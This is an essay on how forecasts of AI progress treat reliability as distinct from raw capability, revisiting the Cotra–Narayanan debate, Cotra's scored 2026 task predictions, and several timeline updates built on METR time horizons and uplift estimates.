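*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published in *Asterisk* in April 2025, was mainly about how models will become reliable. They discussed why GPT-4 hadn't led to useful personal assistants within weeks, when many people had expected it to. Narayanan blamed a *capability–reliability gap*, along with cost, security and models' poor grasp of context. He said tools for writing research reports were more useful than shopping agents because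 a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. He expected models to learn to handle unusual cases largely through work in real organisations, which takes time.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, suspected that the gap reflected a lack of one or two abilities, mainly noticing one's own errors and learning from little data. Once models matched people at those abilities, developers might not need to improve reliability one task at a time, because an agent that catches its own mistakes becomes more reliable at nearly every kind of task.

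The Princeton reliability study partly supports Cotra's diagnosis, since the most accurate agent it tested could hardly distinguish the tasks it had failed from those it had completed. But the finding also suggests that higher accuracy alone doesn't make models better at detecting their errors. Narayanan thought the gap was unlikely to close quickly, but he didn't rule it out.

They agreed that Narayanan would substantially change his view if a general-purpose assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights, worked without special setup, and was good enough for him to want to use it. Companies can sell an assistant for these tasks without meeting those conditions, since a user who has to check every booking still has the problem he described.

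### How earlier predictions turned out

Cotra's forecasts offer the most direct comparison between ability and reliable use. In January 2026 she listed ten tasks in pairs and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She scored these forecasts in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

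| Area | Easier task | Result | Harder task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at a newer game | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one | Not done |
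| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Event planning | Organise a birthday party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from done |

AI had thus more or less achieved a mathematical result that Cotra had given a 20% chance, but it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party, which she had given 80%. She wrote that AI seemed to have every skill needed for the party, but nobody appeared to be using agents for the whole job. For the wedding, she expected poor reliability and judgment to be serious obstacles. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. However, she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, and AI tends to do better on such tasks.

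Results in mathematics clearly refute nostalgebraist's prediction, in a July 2021 draft, that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it". By August 2026, agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them, though reinforcement learning contributed to this along with scale. The draft's claim that scale makes existing strengths steadier has held up much better.

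Several of Ruthenis's predictions have also failed. He expected reports of AI making discoveries on its own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked, but the reports of the proofs were neither. He said game-playing agents get stuck in loops and escape only by accident. In May 2026, however, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and in June Claude Fable finished a later version in about 50 hours of play. He expected rival views to lose support by the end of 2025. Instead, many experts began predicting in early 2026 that AI would soon start improving itself at explosive speed, as 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* recounts.

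His claim that software agents break down in complex codebases was wrong about ability but partly right about dependability. In tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 could fully solve nearly half of the change requests, but it solved very few of them every time. He was also right that progress would be fastest where answers are easy to verify. He added the caveat that his other predictions might not hold if AI solved mathematics. AI hasn't solved all of mathematics, but it has made enough progress that this caveat seems to apply.

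The proofs are strong evidence against the simple form of the absence reading. Nobody had published solutions to these questions, so the models couldn't have copied them, and a long proof requires many correct choices of method in a row. The models may have recombined known techniques, which is also how human mathematicians prove most theorems.

These proofs are much weaker evidence about everyday reliability. Mathematicians need only one correct proof, and a proof checker can reject the failures with little effort. A proof found once in 1,000 attempts is as certain as one found every time. A travel agent with that success rate would be useless, because each wrong booking costs money and no program can certify the right one. A list of solved problems also leaves out those the same systems failed to solve. The proofs show a high pass@k on some very hard problems but are almost no evidence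 about pass^k. Epoch AI's tests of November 2026, in which no model met the standard for its employees, concern work more like the travel agent's.

### What current forecasts assume about reliability

Forecasters disagree partly because they require different degrees of reliability. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought AI would need an 80% time horizon of one year to reach that point, down from the three years he had previously required.

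If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, it takes about six months to grow from one year to three. So roughly a third of the change in his forecast may have come from lowering the required time horizon, a judgment prompted by an impressive model. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a huge weakness of the method was that nobody knew which time horizon was enough, or whether any was.

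They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Uplift partly reflects reliability, because engineers don't gain much speed if they spend a lot of time repairing an agent's work. But it measures the value of AI combined with the people who check it, so it is less useful for predicting how AI would do without them.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their AI timelines much shorter on November 10. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and the forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup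 that large less than a 4% chance.

All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as the point where a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler calculations for the superhuman researcher mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. They published quickly and warn of possible errors, but doubt any would change the main conclusions.

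The two milestones require very different kinds of reliability. AI systems that do research can succeed despite many mistakes if they are fast and cheap to run and if experiments expose most of the bad ideas. Surpassing experts at virtually all tasks would include work like planning a wedding, where a mistake may not show until it is too late to fix. The forecast for that milestone therefore assumes that the difference in reliability between mathematics and event planning could largely disappear within about a year, perhaps because AI systems doing research would find a way to remove it. That is possible, but the evidence for it is mostly about the speed of research, not about how reliable AI is at other work.

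Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a more cautious forecast and states its standard, which is success at 80% of tasks that take a person a month. At that point, automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. Assuming that time horizons double every 170 days, the forecast was that this would take four years, until around 2029. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A working month of about 167 hours is 400 times as long, so reaching it takes 8.6 doublings, or about 1,470 days.

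The author was not very confident in a four-year extrapolation, and horizons have since grown faster. At the doubling time of 3.6 months given in one recent report, the same 8.6 doublings would take about two years and seven months and end in early 2028. In that case, most of the apparent disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about how fast trends are moving.

The 80% threshold implies a much higher success rate on shorter tasks. Under Ord's rule of a constant failure rate, an agent that completes 80% of month-long tasks would complete 99% of tasks that take about seven and a half hours, roughly a working day. Real agents may depart from this rule, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. But if the rule holds even approximately for ordinary work, an agent that meets this standard would be dependable enough for most of what people do in a day. If it holds only for tasks that a program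 can score, AI could speed up its own development while people still hesitate to trust it with everyday tasks such as booking a flight.
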